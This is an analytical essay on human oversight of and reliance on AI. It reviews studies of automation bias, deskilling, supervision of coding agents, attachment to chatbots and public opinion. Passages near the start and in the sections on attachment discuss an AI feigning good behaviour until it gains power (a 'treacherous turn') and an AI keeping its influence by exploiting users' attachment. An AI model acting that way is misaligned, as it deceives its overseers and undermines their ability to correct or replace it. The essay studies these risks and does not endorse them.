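A caseworker who follows this rule can still stop checking too soon. Checking is worthwhile if the true failure rate is above 1%, but an assistant that fails 2% of the time has about a 14% chance (0.98^98) of producing 98 good results in a row. Once she stops, she learns of failures only if somebody complains, so her estimate never improves. The office could avoid this by checking one file in ten at random for as long as it used the assistant. In 1,000 files with a 2% failure rate, it would find two of the 20 failures on average and have an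 87% chance of finding at least one.

A more serious problem, which random checks don't solve, is that the model depends on the next case being like the earlier ones. An assistant's record on routine claims is little evidence of what it would do if it could rewrite the office's procedures, or if nobody could reverse its decisions. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the assistant behaves well on routine files but would behave badly with more authority. Good routine work is equally likely either way, so the chance is still 10% after 98 or even 10,000 good results.

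An AI could have an excellent record because it is waiting for what Bostrom calls a "treacherous turn", behaving well only until it is strong enough to act against people, or because it is an honest system that has never handled a hard case. The record also loses some of its value as evidence when a supplier replaces the underlying model, although the product's name and the caseworkers' habits may stay the same.

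### Doctors who follow AI advice

Some of the best recent tests of reliance come from medicine, because researchers can plant errors in the advice and compare doctors' answers with a known diagnosis. Even doctors trained to use AI follow some of the wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. They received advice from ChatGPT-4o, which they were free to ignore. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output. For half of them, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases.

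Doctors who got the flawed advice scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others, a gap of 12 percentage points, or 14 after statistical adjustment. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, doctors lost about 28 points on each of those. As Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so it doesn't show that the training was useless.

Better cues about when to doubt AI advice can help. In a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors trained in AI used ChatGPT-5.1, whose advice again contained errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three language models from different families. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. The light helps doctors calibrate their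 trust by showing which advice to examine, but it would be less useful if all the models missed the same errors.

A person who agrees with a wrong AI may have made the same mistake independently rather than deferred to it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports a study in which 13 Spanish family doctors conducted 260 difficult consultations with simulated patients. The doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three 75% of the time when they could see an AI's suggestions on screen, and 62% of the time when they couldn't. When the AI was wrong, doctors who saw its suggestions agreed with it 56% of the time. But doctors who couldn't see them reached the same wrong diagnosis 39% of the time, so at most 17 percentage points of the agreement came from the AI, and that difference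 could be due to chance. The paper lists the company that makes the AI among the authors' affiliations.

A missing warning can mislead people as well. Sánchez describes a study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. The readers' median detection rate for cancers the AI had missed was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small, and its cases included far more AI errors than would occur in a screening clinic. A caseworker might also search a file less carefully if the assistant had flagged nothing.

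When an AI's errors are rare, the total harm from relying on it can be small. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial of AI assistance for pathologists in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings. Only 12 readings met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting the AI's error, and assistance improved diagnoses more often than it worsened them.

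Doctors also ignore good advice. In a trial by Goh and colleagues that Sánchez reviews, 50 doctors scored 76% on difficult cases with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses, but not clearly beyond what the AI achieved alone. These results count against the idea that people simply obey a capable machine. They also give a hospital a reason to remove the doctor from some decisions, because it would be paying for a human check that didn't improve the answers, or even made them worse.

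### Whether skills fade

If people lose the ability to work without AI, handing over a task becomes harder to reverse. The most widely reported evidence of this loss comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). Four Polish clinics introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen during a bowel examination, then used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI before and after the system was introduced. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

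In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) did withdraw the AI. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The Norwegian researchers counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so detection levels in the two countries aren't directly comparable.

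| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 experienced doctors in Poland | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| 6 experienced doctors in Norway | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced doctors in Norway | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Norwegian doctors showed no significant loss of skill after they stopped using the AI. The less experienced group had a higher rate in the last phase, but the three doctors in that group with the lowest rates at the start carried out only 56 of its 476 examinations in that phase. The improvement disappeared once the researchers allowed for which doctor did each examination, so it doesn't show that the group had learned from the AI.

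Something other than lost skill may explain the Polish result. The clinics carried out 795 examinations in the three months before AI was introduced and 1,382 in the three months after, mostly because Poland had suspended its screening programme, which let them take more patients from the waiting list. Different patients or busier doctors could have lowered the detection rate. Detection with AI was also below the level before its introduction, which is hard to explain if the doctors had only become worse at working without it. Budzyń and colleagues still found a decline after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but they had no data on how long doctors spent looking.

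The Norwegian trial had clearer phases, but it doesn't rule out a loss of skill. Its margin of error for experienced doctors allows a fall from 28% to about 23%. The AI also didn't help those doctors find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it much. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a single-centre study covering 2021 to 2023, found no deterioration either. Months of AI use may weaken doctors' ability to spot polyps, but present evidence doesn't establish this.

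Randomised experiments show a quicker effect on simpler tasks. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three online experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, some participants worked on 12 fraction problems with GPT-5, and could get an answer by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave them three more problems. Participants solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while people who had worked alone throughout solved 74% and skipped 11%.

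The first experiment was biased because it excluded people who did badly on the early problems, and weak participants could avoid exclusion with the AI's help. A second experiment corrected this with a pretest taken without AI. The difference shrank, with people who had used AI solving 71% of the final problems and the others 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, people who had used AI solved 76% of the final problems and skipped 8%, while the others solved 89% and skipped 1%.

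Part of the gap in the fractions experiments is probably due to practice, since the group without AI had just solved nearly a dozen problems themselves. Participants also earned nothing extra for correct answers, and the researchers tested them only minutes after removing the AI. In the second experiment, the decline was concentrated among the 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers. Those who had asked for hints did about as well as people without AI, but participants chose how to use the AI, so the two groups of AI users may have differed in other ways.

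Two of the researchers, Grace Liu and Rachit Dubey, had also worked on the frozen-lake graphs. They and their colleagues compare the danger to the "boiling frog" effect, because each small act of reliance seems harmless at the time. They suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so that working alone feels harder and asking the AI becomes more tempting. Such a shifting baseline for effort is plausible, but the researchers acknowledge that a session of about 15 minutes can't show whether the effect builds up over months.

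### How programmers supervise an AI agent

Programmers have given AI agents more freedom than most other workers have. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analyses how people's supervision of Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software, changes as they use it more. When Anthropic collected the data, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default, but they could choose to approve everything automatically. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

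Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops. Anthropic's interpretation is that as people gain experience, they move from approving each step in advance, which leaves little need to interrupt, to letting Claude work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

This explanation is reasonable, but Claude Code was also becoming more capable. Between August and December 2025, its success rate on the hardest tasks set by Anthropic's staff doubled, while their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Users may have checked less because its record had improved, as they should under the checking model.

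The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of good supervision than it looks. Only 32% of interruptions supplied missing context or corrections. Another 17% occurred because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users interrupted because they had enough help to continue alone. The interruption rate also leaves out approval requests, each of which gives new users a chance to stop a bad action. New users might therefore be supervising more closely than experienced users, despite interrupting less.

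The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more comfortable with automation from the start, which could explain part of the increase. Anthropic notes that some of it may also come from users changing a default setting that never suited them.

In data from other software built on Claude, people were involved in some way in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Complex tasks also make it hardest for an outsider to tell whether an agent has done something subtly wrong.

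Approving each action by hand may have been a weak safeguard. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approved 97% of permission requests, and the company thinks manual review can become habitual. The figure alone can't establish that, because if 97% of the requested actions were safe, a perfectly careful user would approve 97%, and someone who hardly read the requests might too.

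Approval and interruption rates don't measure how many errors people catch, so they can't separate complacency from better supervision. Anthropic could test for the difference by planting harmless but clearly wrong actions in the sessions of consenting users. If experienced users caught as many of these as new users did while spending less time on approvals, they would have become better supervisors. If they caught fewer, the growth in automatic approval would be at least partly due to complacency.

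Anthropic has since made auto mode, which lets Claude work for longer without stopping for permission, the default on most of its plans. It reports that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested, so the change may well have made the product safer. New users no longer start by approving each action, so they may never form the habit that earlier users gave up after hundreds of sessions.

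## How weeks and months of chatbot use change trust and attachment

Programmers let Claude Code work alone to save time, but people also talk to chatbots for company or for advice about their private lives, which they can seldom check against a right answer. Someone who grows fond of a chatbot may be slower to suspect it and more reluctant to give it up. Attachment could therefore make it harder to notice slow manipulation and to take back authority once it has been handed over. To learn whether attachment grows with use, researchers have to follow the same people over time.

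Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) report the most detailed experiment of this kind in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They first surveyed 2,028 UK adults. A third had used AI for company, social contact or emotional support in the previous year, mostly through general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT.

The researchers then made five versions of one language model, Llama 3.1, that differed in how much they encouraged a relationship with the user. They did this with a steering vector, a pattern of numbers added to the model's internal activity as it wrote. Adding the vector made the model joke, claim feelings and experiences of its own, and show interest in the user. Subtracting it made the model cold and formal. The vector's strength ranged from –1 to +1 across the five versions.

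In the main trial, each of the 2,028 people talked to one randomly assigned version of the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half were randomly assigned to discuss personal matters and the other half to discuss UK policy. Half had a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations. In a second trial, another 1,506 people had a single session and, about a month later, answered more questions.

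After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points per session while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19, so slightly more than half of the change came from people finding the cold versions more engaging. The two kinds seemed about equally helpful throughout.

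Attachment, by contrast, grew over the month. Each Friday, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week", which measures what the researchers call separation distress. Ratings over the month averaged 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions than with the cold ones. The fitted trend rose by roughly 8 points with the warmest version and 4 with the coldest. Participants felt less understood as the weeks passed, especially by the warmer versions.

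Most of the rise in distress came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so it may reflect a reaction to the ending more than an attachment that grew week by week. Some participants may also have been sorry to lose a pleasant paid task, but that can't explain the difference between versions, since everyone got the same pay.

Attachment peaked at a warmth setting of +0.5, and the warmest version put some people off. Kirk and colleagues also tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that each year's models were more relationship-seeking than the previous year's. The typical 2025 model behaved as if set to about +0.3.

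The vector changed the model's sycophancy, or tendency to tell users what they want to hear, as well as its warmth. In separate tests, the model's sycophancy score rose from 37% at a setting of –1.5 to 89% at +1.5. The trials used a narrower range of settings, but participants may have become attached partly because the model agreed with them.

### Liking and wanting

Research on addiction distinguishes liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually go together, but a gambler may keep returning to a machine that no longer gives much pleasure. Kirk and colleagues measured liking with ratings of how engaging and likeable the chatbot was, and wanting with separation distress. They then sorted participants by whether each measure rose or fell over the month.

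| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The researchers see signs of dependency in the 23% who liked the chatbot less but wanted it more. For every 23 people who talked to a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one, one extra person showed this pattern. It was one extra person for every 11 when the researchers compared people who discussed personal matters with a warm version to people who discussed policy with a cold one.

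"Dependency" is a strong word for liking a chatbot less while wanting it more. The sorting used only the direction of each trend, so a tiny fall in liking counted as much as a large one. Liking and wanting also mostly moved together. Liking fell for 41% of people and wanting rose for 68%, so if the two were unrelated, about 28% of people (0.41 × 0.68) would have shown both changes. Fewer actually did. The random comparison is better evidence, and it suggests that a relationship-seeking chatbot makes the pattern moderately more common.

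The fading appeal is desensitisation only in the sense that a feeling weakened, and that feeling was pleasure, not unease. The sadness grew, which is the opposite of desensitisation. The trials don't show whether people worried less about AI or checked its answers less carefully.

Fading charm would hurt an AI that was trying to keep its position, but users' reluctance to stop using it would help. The result for the cold versions may matter more in a benefits office, where software is usually formal. A dull assistant wouldn't need to charm caseworkers if they warmed to it simply by using it every day.

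### Friend, tool or conscious being

Participants mostly saw their chatbot more as a tool than a friend, but those with a relationship-seeking version placed it 14 points closer to "friend" on a 100-point scale. This difference appeared within the first week and then stayed about the same.

Repeated contact with one chatbot also apparently changed what people believed about AI in general. After a month of talking to a warm version, people scored about 5 points higher on whether AI is really conscious and can feel things, although most still thought it wasn't. After a single session, the difference was under 1 point and could easily be chance. Such beliefs could lead to legal acceptance of AI, because people who think an AI can suffer may support giving it rights or object to switching it off.

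A month with a warm version also raised people's stated likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future by 6 points, while a single session had no detectable effect. The month of use did not measurably improve loneliness, depression or general wellbeing. Participants felt slightly better straight after talking to a warm version, but that benefit shrank over the month.

### Five days of advice

Trust can grow within days. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at Google DeepMind in which 992 people had five daily conversations with a chatbot about their relationships with other people. The chatbot had no personal information about one group, summaries of earlier conversations with another, and profiles of a third drawn from a long questionnaire.

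In all three groups, people found the chatbot more competent and useful as the days went by, and felt closer to it. Closeness averaged 4.2 and rose by about 0.6 points from the first session to the fifth. People also said they were more willing to follow its advice, and they shared more personal details in their messages. Participants in the stealth persuasion experiment also came to trust their platform slightly more before any persuasion began.

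Personalisation hardly affected the growth in closeness, competence or usefulness. At first it made people less willing to take advice, though the group with questionnaire profiles gradually caught up. Personal details in people's messages increased fastest when the chatbot remembered earlier sessions, but these participants didn't describe their conversations as more intimate than others did. Kirk and colleagues also found that memory mostly made no difference, although participants clearly noticed it. Over periods of up to a month, these experiments give little support to the claim, made by proponents of the slow-manipulation theory, that memory is one of an AI's main advantages over human propagandists.

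After five days, participants also found it more acceptable to tell a chatbot intimate things and to seek friendship, care or advice from it. The largest change, 0.74 points, was for sharing intimate information. Of the results in these experiments, this is the closest to a shifting baseline, in which people's sense of what is normal changes. But no group went without a chatbot, so Akbulut and colleagues can't separate the effect of the conversations from that of answering the same questions twice. Participants who had just spent days confiding in a chatbot also had a motive to call that acceptable.

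People can come to trust AI more in one respect but not in others. A three-wave survey described in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) found that people came to see AI as more reliable and accepted it in everyday and professional work, but still thought using it for an academic thesis was unethical. A caseworker might similarly trust an AI assistant's summaries more each year and still object to letting it decide claims.

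### A year of change

*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) followed 114 American adults for about 14 months. They had taken part in an earlier five-week experiment that required some of them to use a chatbot for social and emotional purposes for at least ten minutes a day. Their average scores changed as follows.

| Measure | June 2024 | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
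| Self-rated dependence (5 to 20) | 6.01 | 6.33 | 6.87 |
| Positive attitudes to AI (1 to 5) | 3.84 | 3.90 | 3.65 |
| Negative attitudes to AI (1 to 5) | 3.45 | 3.54 | 3.17 |

Average dependence rose by less than 1 point on a scale with a range of 15 and stayed close to the minimum. Dependence increased for 41% of people and stayed the same or fell for the rest.

The fall in negative attitudes looks like desensitisation in the sense of weaker concern. But positive attitudes also fell, and they should have risen if an AI were slowly persuading people to think well of it. People depended on it a little more while feeling less strongly about it. That fits gradual disempowerment better, and it is also how people treat most technology once the novelty has gone.

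It is unclear how much of this came from using chatbots, because the study had no comparison group that avoided AI, and both the products and the news about them changed a great deal during the year. The one randomised comparison, from the original experiment, found no lasting effect. A year later, people who had been told to use a chatbot every day scored 7.06 on dependence and the others scored 6.58, a difference that could be due to chance.

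The sample may also understate the risk. Of the 149 people who finished the original experiment, 35 didn't answer the later survey. Compared with those who did, they were younger and more impulsive, and more of them had reported a mental-health condition at the start (74% versus 47%). The two groups' dependence scores had been similar in August 2024, but Suh and colleagues don't know what happened afterwards to the people who dropped out.

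Dropout is a much bigger problem in *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which surveyed 1,182 users of the companion app Character.AI and tried to survey them again about a year later. Only 439 responded, and 108 of those had stopped using chatbots. The share of the original group still using chatbots could therefore be anywhere from 28%, if everyone who didn't respond had stopped, to 91%, if none of them had. The paper links sustained companionship to lower wellbeing through reduced human contact. Its statistical model adjusts for dropout, but the adjustment depends on assumptions about the missing people. The 108 who stopped do show that attachment to a companion app is often reversible.

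Averages also hide large differences between people. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) describes a 12-week study of 25 chatbot users. Their relationships with the chatbots generally formed gradually, but they varied widely in how much they disclosed. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) describes a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which people who trusted the chatbot more at the start tended to become more dependent on it. An AI that needed to influence only a few officials could succeed with the most trusting ones, even if most people hardly changed.

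### Whether attachment survives a new model

Frequent replacement of AI models would be a less serious obstacle to gradual manipulation than it seemed if users carried their trust and affection over to the next model.

In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 users of the companion apps Replika and Character.AI, then had 110 of them talk once a week for four weeks to a chatbot with no special personality. From the first week, people's views of their own companion strongly predicted their views of the new chatbot.

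The researchers also conclude that from the third week, people's responses to the plain chatbot became more like their responses to their own companions. Attachment to the plain chatbot was 0.30 points lower than attachment to people's own companions after the first session, then 0.79, 0.37 and 0.24 points lower after the second, third and fourth. The last gap is about the same as the first, which looks more like a dip and a recovery than a steadily growing bond. At the end, people still felt a clearly less intense relationship with the plain chatbot than with their own companions.

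Participation fell from 110 people to 84, and those who left tended to be less engaged, which would make the remaining group look more attached. These dropouts probably don't explain the whole recovery. Eleven participants left between the second and fourth sessions. For their departure alone to shrink the gap from 0.79 to 0.24, they would have had to rate the plain chatbot about 5 points below their own companion on a seven-point scale.

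Some users care which model they have. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes research on Replika's removal of erotic role-play and OpenAI's introduction of GPT-5. When an update disrupted what users saw as their AI's identity, they felt separation distress as well as disappointment. In surveys, active Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology they were asked about, and only a pet ranked higher.

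Both effects would help an AI that was trying to keep its influence. Users who oppose an update make it harder for a company to replace a model, and if the company does so anyway, the successor may inherit some of their trust. However, the evidence comes from people who had chosen AI companions. Caseworkers who use a program to summarise rent arrears are unlikely to grieve when it is replaced.

### What people say and what they do

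Nearly all these results are people's own reports of their feelings. Kirk and colleagues also tested behaviour by telling participants at the end that the servers would shut down. People could leave at once or spend some of their own time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% stayed to say goodbye. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month of conversations as after one session, but the researchers hadn't assigned people to the two trials at random. People who used a relationship-seeking version had reported more sadness than people who used a cold one, but overall they were not significantly more likely to say goodbye.

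Participants in the main trial earned £12 an hour plus bonuses for completing each week, and 91% of those who started reached the final session. Dropout is therefore a minor problem, but the payments also make it hard to tell how many people would have returned without them. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, add that people may talk differently when they have to keep appointments and know that researchers are recording them. They also note that research on manipulative chatbots has concentrated on single sessions, although persuasion spread over many sessions is harder to detect.

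The most important question for the gradual manipulation hypothesis is whether attachment makes people easier to influence. Kirk and colleagues had participants discuss moral dilemmas and charitable donations with the chatbot each week, but left the results for a separate paper. After participants' five days of conversations, Akbulut and colleagues tested whether they would accept an AI's impossible suggestions for new uses of a household object. Personalisation made no detectable difference, but they ran the test only once, so it can't show whether people had become less careful.

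Researchers could plant errors in the chatbot's advice in the first and fourth weeks to see whether people with a warm chatbot became worse at catching them than people with a cold one.

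## Whether the public is coming to accept AI in charge

Opinion polls can show whether whole countries are becoming more willing to let AI make decisions, if pollsters ask representative samples the same question over several years. Trials with a few thousand chatbot users can't show this. Polls can detect weaker feelings and less concern about AI, but not whether people check its work less carefully.

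### American opinion since 2021

The Pew Research Center has asked Americans six times how the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel. Its *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives these percentages for people who were more concerned than excited.

| Survey | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
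| December 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| August 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| August 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| June 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| June 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Concern about AI jumped by 14 points in the months after the release of ChatGPT and has been level since. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) shows that the 2021 question had a different introduction, but the wording has not changed since December 2022, so the different introduction can't explain the jump. The share who were more excited than concerned halved, from 18% in 2021 to 9% in 2026.

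The average stayed level, but between 2023 and 2026 concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. That fall is the clearest sign of fading concern in any of these polls. Only 8% of the older group were mainly excited in 2026, compared with 7% in 2023. Most of those who stopped being mainly concerned now feel concern and excitement equally. They may have grown used to AI, or they may have found it useful while still worrying about it.

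Concern about AI has risen more among Americans under 30 than in any other age group. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that they were also the age group most likely to use AI in their personal lives, with 73% doing so in late 2025. If contact with AI dulled concern, they should have been the first to become less concerned.

Other pollsters have found similar results. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five polls that used random samples but worded their questions differently. Negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five. Wording affects the size of the gap, because many people choose a middle answer when one is offered.

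Americans' views of AI grew more favourable until 2025 and then less favourable in 2026, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). The share who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly rose for two years to 31%, then slipped to 27%, still above its 2023 and 2024 levels. Gallup's figures up to 2025 could reasonably have suggested that Americans were getting used to AI.

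The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked mostly the same people the same questions in early spring and summer 2026. Its *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (2026) shows little change in their general views. The share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country went from 42% to 39%, and the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate it went from 65% to 68%. Both changes could be chance. But opposition to new data centres in their own area rose from 49% to 61%, which Annenberg's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) describes as the only shift in opinion.

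Americans can evidently still change their minds quickly about AI data centers near their homes. But two surveys four months apart are too close together to detect slow acceptance. If negative views were falling by 3 percentage points a year, they would have dropped by only 1 point between the surveys, and the margin of error was nearly 4 points either way, even though the same 1,241 people answered both.

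### Using AI without wanting it to decide

Use has grown much faster than approval. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a July 2026 survey of 5,154 adults, in which 72% had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024. Fewer than one in ten would let AI alone decide who gets a job, a loan, a college place or parole, or whose medical procedure comes first. More would let it assist (34% for hiring and 26% for parole), but for each decision, about half (45–54%) didn't want AI involved at all.

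Public acceptance of AI having the final say shows no sign of growing. In an earlier Rutgers survey of New Jersey, between 7% and 9% would have let AI decide the same five matters, according to ROI-NJ's *Rutgers researchers find broad adoption of AI in N.J* (2025). However, one state is only a rough comparison for the whole country.

The exact Rutgers percentages are less certain than Pew's because the Rutgers researchers recruited people through an online market-research company, though they weighted the answers to match the population. Roser leaves out polls of people who sign themselves up because such polls can be badly wrong. In one, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, while Pew found 3% when it asked a random sample. AI use may also have stopped growing. In Annenberg's random sample, the share who had not used AI in the past month rose from 16% to 21% during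 2026.

There is little conflict between 72% and "fewer than one in ten", because the two questions concern different things. People can ask a chatbot for a recipe without wanting AI to decide who gets parole. To show that people use AI in ways they disapprove of, a survey would have to ask whether they use it for a particular task and whether they approve of that use. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) comes a little closer. About eight in ten Americans wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority, while one in ten had used or planned to use AI to decide how to vote, but these may be different people. A better example, though a small one, is the British public servants who rejected AI for decisions on benefit payments but described colleagues who relied on its output without thinking.

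People who use AI more also trust it more. NORC found that 80% of daily users had at least some trust in the information AI gives them, compared with 56% of occasional users and 20% of people who had never used it. If occasional use caused the 36-point gap between occasional users and people who had never used AI, the 22-point rise in use that Rutgers measured should have raised average trust by about 8 points. But the share of Americans with confidence in AI to act in the public interest stayed at 46%. The two questions about trust differ, and bad news about AI may have cancelled a real effect. A simpler explanation is that people who already trust AI start using it sooner.

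Confidence among Democrats fell from 56% to 44% between the first and latest Rutgers surveys, while among Republicans it rose from 45% to 56%. Growing familiarity should have moved both parties in the same direction, so the split looks more like an effect of politics than of habituation. Negative feelings about AI haven't weakened. The share of Americans who said AI made them angry rose from 19% to 30%, and daily users were about as likely to be worried (48%) as everyone else.

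### The same decisions before and after ChatGPT

The meaning of a survey question about "AI" shifts as the technology changes. In 2021 people might have thought of a voice assistant or a film recommendation, and in 2026 they might think of an agent that runs part of a business. Questions about a particular decision change less in meaning, and two European surveys have asked some of these more than once.

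Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, surveyed about 1,500 Swiss adults in early 2022 and a similar number in the summer of 2023. They asked how acceptable it would be for an AI system to make each of seven decisions, ranging from detecting fake news and pricing insurance to ending a patient's therapy and releasing a prisoner. Both times, they told respondents to think of existing systems and their obvious successors, not superhuman machines from films.

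Averaged across the seven decisions, the share who answered "not acceptable at all" rose from 24% to 30%. The share who thought a human should decide with no help from AI rose from 18% to 26%. Support for letting AI decide alone went from 8% to 7%, a difference that could be due to chance. Most people in both surveys still wanted humans and AI to share the work in some way.

Both surveys used the same seven scenarios, so people had become less willing to accept the same things over those 18 months, the opposite of what desensitisation would produce. The surveys can't show why this happened or what followed. Swiss news coverage of AI grew enormously in this period, and some people may have been reacting to stories about chatbots' mistakes. People are also least likely to be getting used to something during a sudden burst of attention, so a third survey now would be more useful than the first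 two.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, surveyed the UK public about six uses of AI in 2022/23 and again in late 2024. Its report *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) found that people saw about as much benefit as before in most of these uses but had become more concerned. Concern rose especially sharply about systems that assess eligibility for welfare benefits, which worried 44% of people in the first survey and 59% in the second.

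Only 18% of respondents had heard of this use of AI, so most were reacting to a description they had just read. People can't get used to a system they don't know about. A real benefits office could hand its decisions to AI without public protest, and researchers couldn't infer from that whether the public had grown tolerant.

British opinion of AI in general has since become slightly more negative. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reports that 52% of adults saw more risks than benefits in June 2026, up from 48% in October 2023.

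### Countries where people worry less

The United States is an outlier in its concern about AI. *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports Pew's results from 25 countries, where a median of 34% were more concerned than excited and 16% were more excited than concerned. Concern was lowest in South Korea, at 16%, and India, at 19%, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025). Even so, "more excited" was not the most common answer in any country.

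Low concern is evidence of desensitisation only if concern used to be higher. In India, concern seems to be growing. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which draws on annual surveys by the polling company Ipsos, describes a 14-point rise between 2024 and 2025 in the share of Indians who say AI products make them nervous, the largest rise in any country surveyed. Across all the countries, the share of people who say this rose from 39% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has stayed at about half, although the list of countries has changed over time. Pew's American series shows a similar pattern.

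Between 2022 and 2025, the share of people who think AI products have more benefits than drawbacks rose by 12 percentage points in Germany and 10 in France. This is probably the best survey evidence that a public is becoming more accepting of AI. However, it only covers attitudes to products, and people who welcome a better translation app may not want an AI to run the tax office.

Trust in government may explain part of the difference between countries. In the Ipsos surveys, 81% of people in Singapore trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with 31% in the United States. Where trust is that high, people might accept an official transfer of authority to AI even if nobody had worn down their resistance. The United Arab Emirates is moving half of its government's work to AI agents. In a separate online survey, more than 80% of employees there used AI regularly at work,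 and trust in AI was similarly high.

### Three readings of level concern

These polls suggest that people are not desensitised. Concern rose sharply when chatbots arrived and hasn't gone away, anger has grown, and the two surveys with fixed scenarios found more objection the second time. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Quinnipiac University Poll's March 2026 survey found that most Americans would want a person involved in reading medical scans even if an AI had proved more accurate, so better performance alone may not persuade them to give up human control. There are exceptions, such as Americans aged 50 to 64, but they don't amount to a general trend.

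Another reading is that people are delegating more and more to systems they wouldn't choose to put in charge. This fits the Rutgers figures and the users in the 14-month study by Suh and colleagues who came to depend on chatbots slightly more while thinking no better of them. It is compatible with the first reading, since a person can be as worried as ever and still accept whatever the software recommends. If it is right, polls are a poor warning system. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approved nearly all of its requests, and asking how worried they were would not have shown whether they had read those requests.

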